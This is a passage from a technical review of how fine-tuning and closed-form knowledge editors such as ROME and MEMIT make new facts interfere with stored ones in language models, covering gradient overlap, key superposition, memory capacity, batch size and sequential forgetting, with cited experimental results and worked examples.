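Yang, Zhan and colleagues tested the formula most directly. Using five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and four sets of multiple-choice questions, they trained each model on the questions it had got wrong and recorded which of the questions it had got right it then forgot. Among the known questions with negative inner products, they compared the third with the most negative values and the third closest to zero. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-7B forgot 36.0% of the first group and 0.9% of the second. Models forgot more of the first group in all 20 combinations of model and question set, though the difference was sometimes small. On medical questions, Llama-3.2-3B forgot 12.6% of the first group and 11.1% of the second.

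They also calculated how much each weight contributed to the inner product. Typically, between half and three quarters of the weights contributed negatively and the rest positively, so the contributions cancelled out a good deal. When they froze the weights with negative contributions, Qwen2.5-7B forgot none of the MMLU questions it had known, whereas it forgot 17.5% under ordinary fine-tuning. It also learned more of the new ones, 41.6% compared with 28.0%.

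This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because freezing those weights changes the inner product directly. But Yang, Zhan and colleagues used the same known questions to help choose the weights and then to measure forgetting. Some of the forgetting under ordinary fine-tuning might also be a shift towards one answer letter, from which we would learn little about facts.

Ren and Sutherland's theory also predicts how the probabilities of untrained answers change. Ren describes tests on models with 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 prompts with preferred replies. Rephrased versions of a trained reply first became more likely, then less likely. This fits the theory, in which training on a reply raises the probability of similar ones until the gap between the model's prediction and the trained reply has shrunk. Throughout, training also pushes down the probability of every other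 reply, because probabilities must add up to 1. Replies to other prompts in the training set kept becoming more likely as answers to the wrong prompt. With edited facts, the same process could produce errors like "Alençon", an answer that Pletenev and colleagues' model gave thousands of times.

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, tested the side effects of 1,320 short texts by inserting each one into a training batch of eight for 20 to 40 steps. After training on a text that linked joy with the colour vermilion, a model also suggested vermilion as the colour of polluted water. Such errors were common if the text's keyword (here, vermilion) had a probability below about 0.001 before training, and rare above that. This may be because the weights move further in total when the keyword starts out less likely, since the gap between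 its probability and 1 takes longer to shrink. The size of the first step can't explain the threshold, because this gap is 0.999 at a probability of 0.001 and 0.9 at 0.1.

Sun and colleagues also inserted pairs of texts on different themes, such as colours and jobs. Each text caused as many side effects as it did alone, as the formula predicts when the inner product is near zero. Each text had its own place in the batch, so adding the second did not weaken the training on the first.

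Measured cosines between gradients vary widely. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports an average of 0.54 between different wordings of a prompt in Llama-3.2-1B. If the gradients are equally long, a step on one wording lowers the loss on another by only about half as much, which helps to explain why generalization lags behind reliability. In *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026), the cosine between ordinary text and a task inserted into the training data was 0.10 in a model with 20 million parameters and practically zero in one with a billion. If facts behave the same way, unrelated ones in a large model mostly dilute one another and seldom conflict. It is hard to guess from the meaning of facts which ones will conflict, since *GradientSpace* (2025) found that the similarity of two sentences' embeddings, numerical summaries of their content, poorly predicted the similarity of their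 gradients in Llama-2-7B.

The evidence for edited facts is less direct because it comes from closed-form editors. In *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested two of these, ROME and MEMIT, on facts that ought to change along with an edit. The cosine similarity between the two facts' gradients correlated with how well the change carried over, at up to 0.85. It also helped to explain some errors. After an edit that made Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, a model might answer "Syria" when asked which language he speaks. The gradients for such wrong answers were more similar to the edit's gradient than those for the right answers were. But Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation for facts that ought to stay the same, which are the facts that interference damages.

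Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, did find that the cosine between two facts' gradients correlated with the size of the side effect, using 1,000 pairs of edited and unedited facts per model. Rank correlations ranged from 0.31 to 0.69 across five closed-form editors and three models, and were weakest in Llama-3-8B, the largest model. A moderate correlation is about what one would expect, because the cosine leaves out the gradients' lengths, which the formula includes. The study also measured only the absolute size of the change, whereas the formula predicts its direction. The similarity of the model's internal activations for the two facts was a better predictor, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.92.

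## How facts share the same weights

A model of a single layer helps explain why similar activations predicted side effects so well in the tests by Baser and colleagues. The activations determine which weights a fact relies on, so editing one fact also affects any other fact with similar activations.

### One layer as a memory

Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, which consists of two weight matrices with a nonlinear step between them. The second matrix, $W$, turns an input vector $k$ into an output vector $v = Wk$, which later layers use to produce the answer. ROME and MEMIT treat this matrix as a *linear associative memory*. The input is the *key*, which represents the subject (such as France), and the output is the *value*, which carries the model's stored information about the subject. To edit a fact, these methods change $W$ so that the same key produces a new value.

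Suppose an edit has to change the output for key $k_e$ by $\delta$. Many different changes to $W$ would do this. ROME picks the one that disturbs the outputs for a large sample of other keys the least, measured by the sum of squares:

$$\Delta W = \delta\,\frac{k_e^\top C^{-1}}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}$$

Here $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the sampled keys. Hu, Cao and colleagues, in *Knowledge in Superposition*, multiply this weight change by another fact's key, $k_j$, to find how far the edit shifts that fact's value:

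$$\Delta W\,k_j = p\,\delta, \qquad p = \frac{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_j}{k_e^\top C^{-1} k_e}$$

The other fact's value shifts by as much as the edited fact's value if $p = 1$, and not at all if $p = 0$. For $p$ to be 0, the two keys must be at right angles after multiplication by $C^{-1/2}$, which shrinks the directions that many keys have in common.

Fine-tuning depends on keys in a similar way. For one token of text, the gradient for $W$ is $e k^\top$, where $e$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The inner product of two such gradients is

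$$\langle g_i, g_j \rangle = (e_i \cdot e_j)(k_i \cdot k_j)$$

To first order, then, two facts interfere in this layer only if their keys overlap and the changes they need overlap as well.

### Two facts on overlapping keys

Suppose a memory has two weights and outputs a single number. Fact 1 has the key $k_1 = (1, 0)$, and its output must rise by 1. Fact 2 has the key $k_2 = (0.8, 0.6)$, and its output must fall by 1. Both keys have length 1, their cosine is 0.8, and $C$ is the identity matrix. The table shows how different weight changes affect the two outputs.

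| Weight change | Vector | Fact 1 (wanted: +1) | Fact 2 (wanted: −1) | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact 1 alone | (1, 0) | +1 | +0.8 | 1 |
| Fact 2 alone | (−0.8, −0.6) | −0.8 | −1 | 1 |
| Sum of the two single edits | (0.2, −0.6) | +0.2 | −0.2 | 0.63 |
| Fact 1, then fact 2 | (−0.44, −1.08) | −0.44 | −1 | 1.17 |
| Both solved together | (1, −3) | +1 | −1 | 3.16 |

Writing the facts one after the other produces the same conflict as the two opposing gradients did earlier, and the second edit takes fact 1 from +1 to −0.44. Only $(1, -3)$ satisfies both facts. An editor can find it by solving for both facts at once, or approach it by alternating between them many times.

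When two facts have keys with a cosine of 0.8 and require opposite changes in output, the shortest weight change that fits both is more than three times as long as the change for either fact alone. For unit-length keys with cosine $c$ and opposite output changes of size 1, its length is $\sqrt{2/(1-c)}$, which is 1.41 for keys at right angles and 14.1 for a cosine of 0.99. Identical keys have no solution, because one input can't produce two outputs. If both outputs had to change by +1 instead, the overlap would help, and at a cosine of 0.8 a weight change of length 1.05 would be enough for both facts.

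*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for any number of facts. For two facts, the weights must be at least as large as the distance between the values divided by the distance between the keys. In the example, the values must end up 2 apart and the keys are 0.63 apart, which again gives 3.16.

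Long weight changes are a problem because they also disturb every other fact in the memory. For a third key pointing in a random direction, the expected squared disturbance grows with the square of the change's length, so the joint solution disturbs it ten times as much as a single edit does. Writing both facts correctly can therefore do more harm to other facts than writing only one.

### How much keys overlap in real models

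A memory with three dimensions has room for only three keys at right angles to one another. A network can represent more things than it has dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles, an arrangement called *superposition*. Hu and colleagues looked for superposition by computing $p$ for every pair of 128 subjects from CounterFact in 11 models, including GPT-2, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. They found overlapping keys in every layer of every model. Most values of $p$ were close to zero, but a few were very large.

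Even small overlaps add up. Keys in Llama-2-7B have 11,008 dimensions. If they pointed in random directions, two keys would typically overlap by about 0.01, so a single later edit would shift an earlier value by about 1% of a full edit. After 1,000 later edits, the total shift would be about 30% of a full edit, because the sum of shifts in random directions grows with the square root of their number. Hu and colleagues expect linear growth, which would require the shifts to point in similar directions.

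The few large overlaps cause errors after a single edit. In the first layer of GPT-J, the overlap $p$ between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky was 1.00. If an editor changes Mayakovsky's native language to French in that layer, the model also gives French as Bukovsky's. Hu and colleagues suggest that such pairs are closely related in meaning, and note that both men are native Russian speakers. But they also found an overlap of 1.00 between "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1". Both pairs have similar endings, and the key comes from the last token of the subject, so the first layer may not yet have combined that token with the rest of the name. An editor could avoid this kind of overlap by working in a later layer, although Hu and colleagues found more superposition there overall.

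They also report that larger models have less superposition. They measure this with kurtosis, which describes the shape of a distribution and not its width. It shows that overlaps in larger models are more concentrated around zero relative to the few large ones, but it doesn't measure how much smaller a typical overlap is.

Huang and colleagues tested for this damage with five editors on GPT-J and a set of facts connected to each edit. On average, an edit changed the model's answers from right to wrong for 65% of the connected facts that should have stayed the same. The loss was greater when these facts' keys were closer to the edited fact's key. For facts that should have changed along with the edit, moderately similar keys helped, but very similar keys could hurt when the facts needed different new answers. This matches the two-key example, though Huang and colleagues note that they observed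 only a correlation.

In *AdaEdit*, Li and Chu (2025) computed MEMIT's weight changes for 500 facts and set 80% of their entries to zero. The edits worked as well as before, and in sequential editing the scores declined somewhat more slowly. This hints that much of the overlap between facts is unnecessary, since closed-form editors change many weights that a fact doesn't need but that other facts may use.

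### Several facts about one subject

Keeping a model current often means changing several facts about the same person or company. This is the worst case for ROME and MEMIT, which compute the key at the last token of the subject. A language model processes text from left to right, so in "John Smith's employer is" the key can't depend on the word "employer". All facts about John Smith worded this way have the same key.

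Dong, Shen and Xia (2025), in *MEMIT-Merge*, tested this with two sets of 100 false facts. Both sets had the same relations and objects, but one used 100 different names and the other used only "John Smith". MEMIT taught four models 99% to 100% of the facts in a single batch when the names differed, but only 27% to 38% when the name was always the same. With the single name, the success rate dropped sharply with two facts in the batch and was below 50% with ten.

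Dong and colleagues also changed the wording to "The name of the employer of John Smith is", which puts the relation before the subject. The keys then differed even for the same person, and MEMIT did better when the keys were further apart. This is good evidence that the keys caused the difference in performance, because the facts stayed the same.

Their remedy is to compute one value for all the facts about a subject, since facts with identical keys can't have separate values. A value is a long vector, so it can encode both John Smith's employer and his father, and later layers can pick out whichever one the question is about. This raised the success rate for 100 facts about John Smith to between 51% and 71%.

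Most published scores do not reflect this problem, because CounterFact has an average of only 1.1 facts per subject. In *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) built a test set of 4,503 subjects with an average of 4.9 facts each. They edited a series of facts, with the last edit about either the same subject as the first or a different one. The first fact scored much lower at the end when the two edits shared a subject. Later edits therefore overwrote earlier ones, as in the two-key example.

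Duan and colleagues found this only with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, a relative of MEMIT. Fine-tuning was hardly affected, but it started with a lower score, which had less room to fall. Dong and colleagues' results with FT-L are similar. On three of their four models, it scored slightly higher for facts about one subject than for facts about 100. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it fell from 73% to 67%, which could be chance with only 100 facts. There is good reason to expect fine-tuning to be less affected, because its gradient sums contributions from all the tokens of a prompt, including those after the relation, where the keys for different questions about John Smith differ.

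### Matching the values to the keys

In the two-key example, the problem is that similar keys need opposite changes. In *EAMET*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2025) define a score to measure this problem in large batches. For each fact, they compare how similar its key is to every other key with how similar its wanted change is to every other wanted change. They call a mismatch between these two patterns misalignment, and argue that it explains why MEMIT gets worse with more facts.

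Their observational evidence linking misalignment to lower accuracy is weak. With MEMIT on Llama-2-7B, accuracy fell from 98.5% for 200 facts to 86.8% for 1,000, while total misalignment rose from 79 to 554. The total rose partly because it sums over more facts, and misalignment per fact rose from 0.40 to 0.55. On DeepSeek-7B, misalignment per fact rose more, from 0.34 to 0.56, but accuracy fell only from 99.5% to 97.8%.

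The stronger evidence comes from an editor that chooses values to match the pattern of the keys. Dai and colleagues compared it with MEMIT on batches of 10,000 facts and counted an answer as correct only if the model preferred the new object to all others. These are the percentages of correct answers for four of their six models.

| Model | CounterFact: MEMIT | CounterFact: EAMET | ZsRE: MEMIT | ZsRE: EAMET |
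|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.0 | 89.1 | 76.6 | 89.5 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 62.1 | 89.7 | 57.1 | 87.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1 | 90.5 | 54.1 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 93.8 | 93.9 | 78.4 | 85.7 |

On CounterFact, the new method cut misalignment by a factor of 30 or more in both Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. It greatly improved Llama-2-7B's results but made no difference to Qwen2.5-7B's, so misalignment can't be what limits every model. Qwen2.5-7B did gain 37 points on ZsRE, where some facts share a subject. None of these CounterFact facts do, so shared subjects may have been the main problem for that model.

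The table also shows that one update to a few layers can store 10,000 facts. MEMIT reached nearly 94% on Llama-3-8B without any alignment.

### Which facts an update damages most

Most tests of side effects look at facts that researchers expect to be related to the edit. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched more widely, using FACTPROP, a network of 432,562 facts about 100,015 people, places and things. Two facts are neighbours if they share an entity. The researchers changed facts in four recent models with 2 to 31 billion parameters by training LoRA adapters, then tested facts up to five links from the changed ones that the model had previously answered correctly.

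In all four models, the facts most at risk were those with popular answers, meaning answers that many other facts in the network share. This need not conflict with the finding that models have more trouble learning rare facts, because Zhang and colleagues tested only facts that the models had already learned. Changing a fact with a popular answer also tended to do more damage elsewhere, most clearly in Qwen3.5-9B.

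Similar names explained little of this. When the edited and tested entities had nearly identical names, 64% of the tested answers went from right to wrong, compared with 35% to 39% for all other pairs. But less than 1% of the pairs had such similar names. This doesn't rule out overlapping keys, because subjects with different names can still have similar keys.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share more of the model's machinery for looking up answers. In Qwen3.5-9B, changing a popular fact altered the attention paid to neighbouring entities more than twice as much as changing a rare one. The gradient formula suggests another way that changing one fact could affect others. Training on a new answer lowers the output for the old answer, but other facts with that old answer depend on the same output staying high. Even a modest overlap between the facts' keys would then cause a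 conflict, and more facts are exposed to it when the old answer is popular.

The updates seem to have been very disruptive. In Qwen3.5-9B, 94% of the tested facts one link from the changed fact went wrong, as did 75% of those five links away. Zhang and colleagues trained on 150 questions and answers about each changed fact, along with 500 about other things, which is a lot of training for one fact. The smallest model was the most resistant, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues' trend would predict. Since all the models had the same training settings, the updates may have been too strong for the larger ones.

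Zhang and colleagues also tried to protect existing knowledge by penalizing changes in the model's answers to a small set of other facts. In Qwen3.5-9B, this reduced the average share of damaged facts from 80% to 68% when the protected facts were popular, 72% when they were rare and 75% when they were random. These results support protecting popular facts, but they don't support the idea that more popular is always better, because rare facts worked better than random ones, which would be more popular on average.

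### How many facts fit

Interference might occur simply because the weights are full. Testing this requires knowing how much information they can hold. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured this by training adapters on random sequences of tokens, each containing 704 bits of information. General knowledge could not help a model predict these sequences, so any improvement in prediction had to come from memorization.

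In a small model, LoRA adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained weight, and full fine-tuning stored 3.95. How much an adapter stored depended on its placement as well as its size. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, an adapter on the MLP matrices stored 2.27 bits per weight, while one of about the same size on the attention matrices stored 0.53.

As a rough estimate, each fact needs about 14 bits to pick one of 20,000 possible answers, and about 10 more to mark its subject as one of the 3,000 out of a million that have changed. A rank-1 adapter on all the linear layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B has 1.15 million weights and stored 2.0 bits in each, or 2.3 million bits in total. At a cautious 30 bits per fact, that is enough for about 77,000 facts. The 3,000 facts that Pletenev and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a rank-1 adapter would fill only 4% of that capacity. Lack of room therefore probably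 doesn't explain the damage they saw, particularly as some of the worst of it occurred after training on ten facts.

Interference appears so far below the limit partly because Tan and colleagues measured only what the adapter had memorized and did not require the model to keep its other knowledge. An adapter could reach full capacity on their test while making all of the model's other answers wrong.

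Filling the adapters also took many passes through the data. The one for Qwen2.5-1.5B stored 94% of the information in 3,200 sequences, close to the adapter's limit, but only after 320 passes. Pletenev and colleagues made 10 passes, and sequential editing makes one. Similarly, in the two-key example, two weights are exactly enough to get both outputs right when the facts are fitted jointly, but writing each fact once in turn loses one of them.

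Theory allows a more exact comparison between good and bad ways of using the same weights. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, consider a $d \times d$ matrix that has to match $n$ random keys with their $n$ values, so that each key scores its own value above all the others. They prove that, for large $n$, some matrix can do this if

$$d^2 > 2\,n \ln n$$

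and that below this threshold none can. The simplest way to fill the memory is to compute a weight change for each fact by itself and add them all up, like the sum of single edits in the two-key example. This is certain to work only if $d^2 > 8\,n \ln n$. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the formulas give roughly 630,000 facts for the best weights and 174,000 for the simple sum.

With the simple sum, each key retrieves its own value plus a small contribution from every other fact. This noise is typically $\sqrt{n}/d$, which is only 0.08 of the signal for 100,000 facts. But each correct value has to score higher than every other value, so the largest noise matters more than the typical noise. Between the two thresholds, the simple sum still gets nearly all facts right and fails only on a few with unusually large noise. Barnfield and colleagues prove their result by using a small reserved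 part of the matrix to correct just those few.

*Factual recall in linear associative memories* (Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard, 2026) found the same limit by a different method and examined how the best weights reach it. With the simple sum, some correct values score far higher than necessary and others too low. The best weights put each correct value's score just above that of its strongest competitor. An editor that handles each fact separately can't find these weights, because they depend on all the facts together.

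Random keys are also the easy case, because real keys are sometimes nearly identical, as with the two Vladimirs. Facts stored under such similar keys can interfere with each other even when the weights have plenty of unused capacity.

### Why batch size works differently in closed-form editors

Since MEMIT solves for all the facts in a batch together, one would expect it to benefit from large batches. It minimizes the sum of two errors, one for old facts that should stay the same and one for new facts. This leads to the weight change

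$$\Delta W = R K^\top (\lambda C + K K^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the new facts' keys, the columns of $R$ are their wanted changes, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the editor protects old knowledge. Nothing in this formula divides by the number of facts. If the keys don't overlap, each fact gets the same weight change in a batch of 1,000 as it would alone, so the dilution that slows fine-tuning does not occur.

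Facts still conflict, and protecting old knowledge makes the conflict worse. In the two-key example with $\lambda = 0.1$, either fact alone reaches 91% of its wanted change. Together they reach only 67%, because the large weight change that would satisfy both is now penalized. If the two facts needed the same change, they would reach 95%.

Yoon, Gupta and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?*, made 4,096 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B using different batch sizes, from a single batch of all 4,096 down to one fact at a time. The single batch did worst on both the edited statements and paraphrases, and batches of 1,024 did best, though larger batches did less damage to neighbouring facts. The researchers concluded that editors should combine batches with sequential editing instead of aiming for ever larger batches.

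In other experiments on the same model, MEMIT worked better with large batches. In the study by Yang and colleagues, it did best with all 1,000 facts in one batch. *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) reports that MEMIT's results on 2,000 CounterFact edits got worse as the batch size fell from 200 to 100, 50 and 10, most of all at 10.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because Yoon and colleagues' best batch size, 1,024, is almost the same as the largest one that Yang and colleagues tried. Up to about 1,000 facts, large batches did better than small ones in all three studies, and the only evidence against large batches is the single batch of 4,096. Dai and colleagues reached nearly 94% with 10,000 facts in one batch, also on CounterFact and Llama-3-8B, so 4,096 facts are probably not too many in general.

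The choice of $\lambda$ may explain the difference. Yoon and colleagues chose $\lambda$ by testing batches of 1,024 and then used the same value for every batch size, which gives batches of 1,024 an advantage. At that size, one tenfold increase in $\lambda$ cut the success rate from 97.7% to 43.6% and raised the score on neighbouring facts from 73.2% to 87.1%.

Splitting the facts into several batches also weakens the protection of old knowledge, because each batch is penalized only for moving the weights away from where the previous batch left them. Suppose all the keys share one direction, the facts need the same change along it, and $\lambda$ is set so that a single batch makes half of that change. Four equal, smaller batches would together make 59% of it. A larger change makes more edits succeed but also does more harm to neighbouring facts, as Yoon and colleagues observed.

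This can't be the full explanation, because the same pattern appeared with EMMET, an editor that requires the layer to produce every new value exactly and so makes no such compromise. Another possible cause is that all the edits were made in the second of the model's 32 layers, whereas MEMIT normally spreads its changes over several. If keys in such an early layer still depend mostly on the last token of a name, larger batches will contain more names with nearly identical keys. Repeating the experiment in later layers, with $\lambda$ chosen separately for each batch size, would show which of these causes matters more.

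## What happens when single-fact updates are applied one after another

FT-M fell from 56% to 23% on Llama-3-8B, which showed that a model can lose many facts when an editor writes them one after another. The result did not show which updates caused the loss or how much of the lost knowledge was still in the weights.

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) studied both questions in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* They taught Qwen3 models twenty invented facts one after another, then tested the models on the first nineteen. Most of the facts contradict common knowledge.

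### Twenty invented facts in a row

For each fact, a new rank-16 LoRA adapter was trained on all the attention and MLP matrices, using one example per step. The adapter was then merged into the weights, so the next one built on the changed model. The main experiments used Qwen3-4B.

The study compared two kinds of training text. With *repeated statements*, the model trained repeatedly on one sentence in two fixed formats. With *varied examples*, it trained on 24 texts: rewordings of the fact, questions and answers about it, consequences of it in particular situations, and contrasts with the common knowledge it contradicts.

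One of the facts was that Zorvathine, an imaginary metal, melts when cooled below −10 °C. The model had to answer five types of question about each fact, none of which appeared in its training.

| Type | What the model has to do | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | State the fact | How does Zorvathine change phase? | It melts below −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | State it when asked in other words | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
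| Application | Act on the fact | How can you turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Combine it with other knowledge | Would a Zorvathine container stay solid with liquid nitrogen in it? | No, the cold would melt it |
| Counterfactual | Go against the usual expectation | How does cooling affect it, compared with an ordinary metal? | It melts |

*Strict* scoring accepts only the answer the question asks for. *Lenient* scoring also accepts a reply that states the fact without answering the question. If the model responds to the liquid nitrogen question by saying that Zorvathine melts below −10 °C, the reply is correct only under lenient scoring. Under lenient scoring, the original model got 4% right without the fact and 91% with the fact in its prompt.

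After only one write, a model trained on repeated statements could often recite a fact that it couldn't use. Its lenient scores were 26 to 28 points higher than its strict ones, compared with a gap of 3 to 4 points when it was trained on varied examples. Repeating the statements for 192 training steps instead of 24 brought no consistent improvement on application, composition or counterfactual questions. Training on 24 different recall and paraphrase prompts cut the gap from 27.4 to 5.4 points, although none of these prompts showed the model how to apply the fact.

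After all twenty writes, the difference was much larger. The table gives strict accuracy on the first nineteen facts, leaving out the counterfactual questions.

| Training method | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 1 |
| Off-policy distillation | 13 |
| On-policy distillation, forward KL | 27 |
| On-policy distillation, reverse KL | 31 |
| Varied examples | 46 |

On a second set of invented facts, models trained on repeated statements scored 2.9% and models trained on varied examples scored 36.8%. The size of the advantage from varied examples depends somewhat on the facts, but it's too large to be an accident of the first set.

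The three distillation methods train a student to match the word probabilities of a teacher, which is a copy of the model with the new fact in its prompt. The student's prompt leaves out the fact. Off-policy distillation compares the two sets of probabilities on answers the teacher generated in advance, while on-policy distillation compares them on answers the student generates during training. Forward and reverse KL both measure the mismatch, but forward KL weights it by the teacher's probabilities and reverse KL by the student's.

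All three methods used the same varied prompts as the 46% condition, so varied prompts alone don't guarantee good retention. One possible reason for the lower scores is that the teacher for each fact was the model produced by the earlier updates. Any damage from those updates could carry over into the answers the next student learned to imitate.

O'Neill and colleagues also tried 16 combinations of training text, training method, and LoRA or full fine-tuning, and dropped one because its output became repetitive. Models with a larger gap between lenient and strict scores after one write tended to retain less after twenty (a rank correlation of −0.68). A test on a single fact may therefore help predict later forgetting if it checks whether the model can use the fact. However, the correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because about half the combinations used repeated statements and half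 used varied examples, and this difference alone could produce much of it.

### Later training matters more than earlier training

Varied examples might help by storing a fact more firmly or by doing less damage to the facts already there. To separate these effects, O'Neill and colleagues wrote one original fact into the model, followed by ten later facts, and chose the training text for the original fact independently of the text for the later ones. They repeated this for 24 original facts with three random seeds. These are the strict scores on the original fact, in percent.

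| Original fact taught with | Later facts taught with repeated statements | Later facts taught with varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Using varied examples for the later facts raised the score by an average of 37.6 points (95% interval 28.9 to 46.3). Using them for the original fact had no clear effect (−2.4 points, 95% interval −9.2 to 4.1), so teaching a fact with varied examples did little to protect it from the ten updates that followed.

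The facts taught with repeated statements did surprisingly well in the right-hand column, given how badly models used such facts straight after learning them. The later training texts contained many questions with answers, which may have taught the model to use invented facts in its answers more generally. If so, the 37.6 points include some improvement in answering as well as less damage to the original fact.

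The size of the updates could also explain part of the difference. O'Neill and colleagues point out that 24 steps on one repeated sentence move the weights further than 24 steps on varied examples, whose gradients partly cancel. The model might have retained more with smaller updates, even if the text had not varied. Training on repeated statements with a learning rate lowered to match the update size from varied examples would help to settle this.

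O'Neill and colleagues found no clear evidence that facts survive better when updates overlap less. They tested this with O-LoRA, which penalizes a new adapter when the rows of its matrix $A$ overlap with those of earlier adapters. On a scale from 0 (at right angles) to 1 (identical), the penalty lowered the average overlap from 0.0076 to 0.0029. Strict accuracy on application and composition questions was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, which is not a clear improvement across three runs.

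The adapters had hardly any overlap for O-LoRA to remove. Qwen3-4B represents each token with 2,560 numbers, and two random 16-dimensional subspaces of a space that size overlap by 16/2,560, or about 0.006, on average. The adapters were thus almost as separate as random ones even without O-LoRA.

Even when each fact has its own adapter, a new adapter can also affect the model's answers about earlier facts. If a question about an earlier fact gives a layer the input $x$, the new adapter changes that layer's output by $BAx$. This change is zero if $x$ is orthogonal to the rows of the new $A$, but the penalty is computed from those rows and the earlier adapters, not from $x$. The experiment therefore doesn't show that interference between facts is unimportant.

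### Lost access and erasure

A model that answers wrongly may have lost the fact, or it may still store it but fail to recall it. O'Neill and colleagues looked for traces of forgotten facts by tracking the log-probability the model gave to a plain statement of each one. After twenty writes with repeated statements, the model failed every strict question in 54 cases, where a case is one fact in one run. In these cases, a median of 69% of the log-probability gain from the original training remained.

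Suppose training raised a statement's log-probability by 10, making it 22,000 times as likely. If 69% of that gain remained, the statement would be about 1/22 as likely as it was right after training, but still about 1,000 times as likely as in the original model.

The wrong answers support the same conclusion. In these 54 cases, the model gave 327 wrong answers to questions about invented facts, and 225 of them (68.8%) contained something from another invented fact that it had learned later.

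This evidence for lost access is indirect, as O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge. They measured one statement per fact and did not show that the forgotten answers could be recovered from the model. The later training might also have made all short statements of this kind more likely, including ones the model had never seen. Measuring the log-probability of invented facts left out of the training would show how much of the 69% is specific to the forgotten fact.

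The wrong answers may also come from general damage to the model. After twenty writes with varied examples, accuracy on 100 school arithmetic, exam and formatting questions fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. The model also became worse at using new invented facts given in its prompt, with strict accuracy on application and composition questions falling from 83.3% to 73.9%.

But when the experimenters put the twenty written facts back in the prompt, the model got 77.4% of these questions right, compared with 45.6% for the earlier facts when it had to rely on its weights. Most of its failures therefore came from not having the fact available rather than from being unable to reason with it. These figures come from training on varied examples. The models trained on repeated statements, which supplied the 54 cases, had larger updates and may have suffered more general damage.

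Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) give stronger evidence, in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, that a model can lose access to facts it still stores. They trained a transformer on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it only on biographies of new people, whose answers overlapped with those in B but not with those in A. The model's recall of A collapsed well before it had learned the new facts. Recall partly recovered as the model learned them, then declined slowly and permanently. The new training text contained no biographies from A, so the recovered facts must have survived the collapse.

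Palit and colleagues explain this with the same kind of memory as in the two-key example. They write each key as a part that all facts share and a part of its own:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

Here $\mu$ and $e_i$ have length 1, and the $e_i$ of different facts are almost at right angles, so any two keys have an inner product of about $\alpha$. Let $h_a$ be the vector that the first layer produces for an old fact. Training on new facts then moves it at a rate of

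$$\dot h_a \approx -\alpha\,\bar\delta$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average gradient of the new facts' losses with respect to their own vectors. The right-hand side doesn't depend on which old fact it is. All the old vectors move together, towards the new answers, and keep nearly the same positions relative to one another. The information that tells the old facts apart is still there, but the new answers now score higher than the correct ones.

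The recovery depends on normalization, a step in every transformer that rescales vectors to a fixed length. As the shared shift grows, it makes up more of this length, and the part that distinguishes one fact from another shrinks. At first this lowers the loss, because the parts specific to the new facts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, the shift interferes with them too, so further training reverses it. In a version of the memory without normalization, the model never recovered the old facts.

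Other changes are specific to each fact. They start small but accumulate, and further training doesn't reverse them. These changes erase the old facts. Palit and colleagues confirmed the role of the shared shift by subtracting it from the transformer's internal vectors, which eliminated the collapse. In a pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update brought old facts back.

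All this fits what O'Neill and colleagues saw. When a model trains on one repeated sentence, every step pushes it towards the same few words, so the shared shift should be strong, and the model should tend to bring up the latest fact when asked about others. Varied examples spread the push over more words. This is an extrapolation from Palit and colleagues, who trained on whole sets of new facts. If it holds, the next fact in a sequence would also bring a new shift before the model has had much chance to recover from the last one.

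Closed-form editors also seem to hide the old fact more than they erase it. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, made thousands of CounterFact edits with ROME and MEMIT and searched for a small set of weights that all the edits depend on. When they set these weights (usually 10% or less of an edited layer) to zero, the model again preferred the original object in 68% to 82% of edits not used in the search, up from almost none. Switching off the same weights during editing cut ROME's success rate from 98% to 38%.

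Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits work by sending an unusually strong signal to later layers, whose attention then favours the new object and suppresses the old one. The test edits covered the same ten relations as the edits used in the search, so the result might be weaker for other kinds of fact. Still, an edited model can clearly keep much of what the edit was supposed to replace.

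### When the old answer comes back

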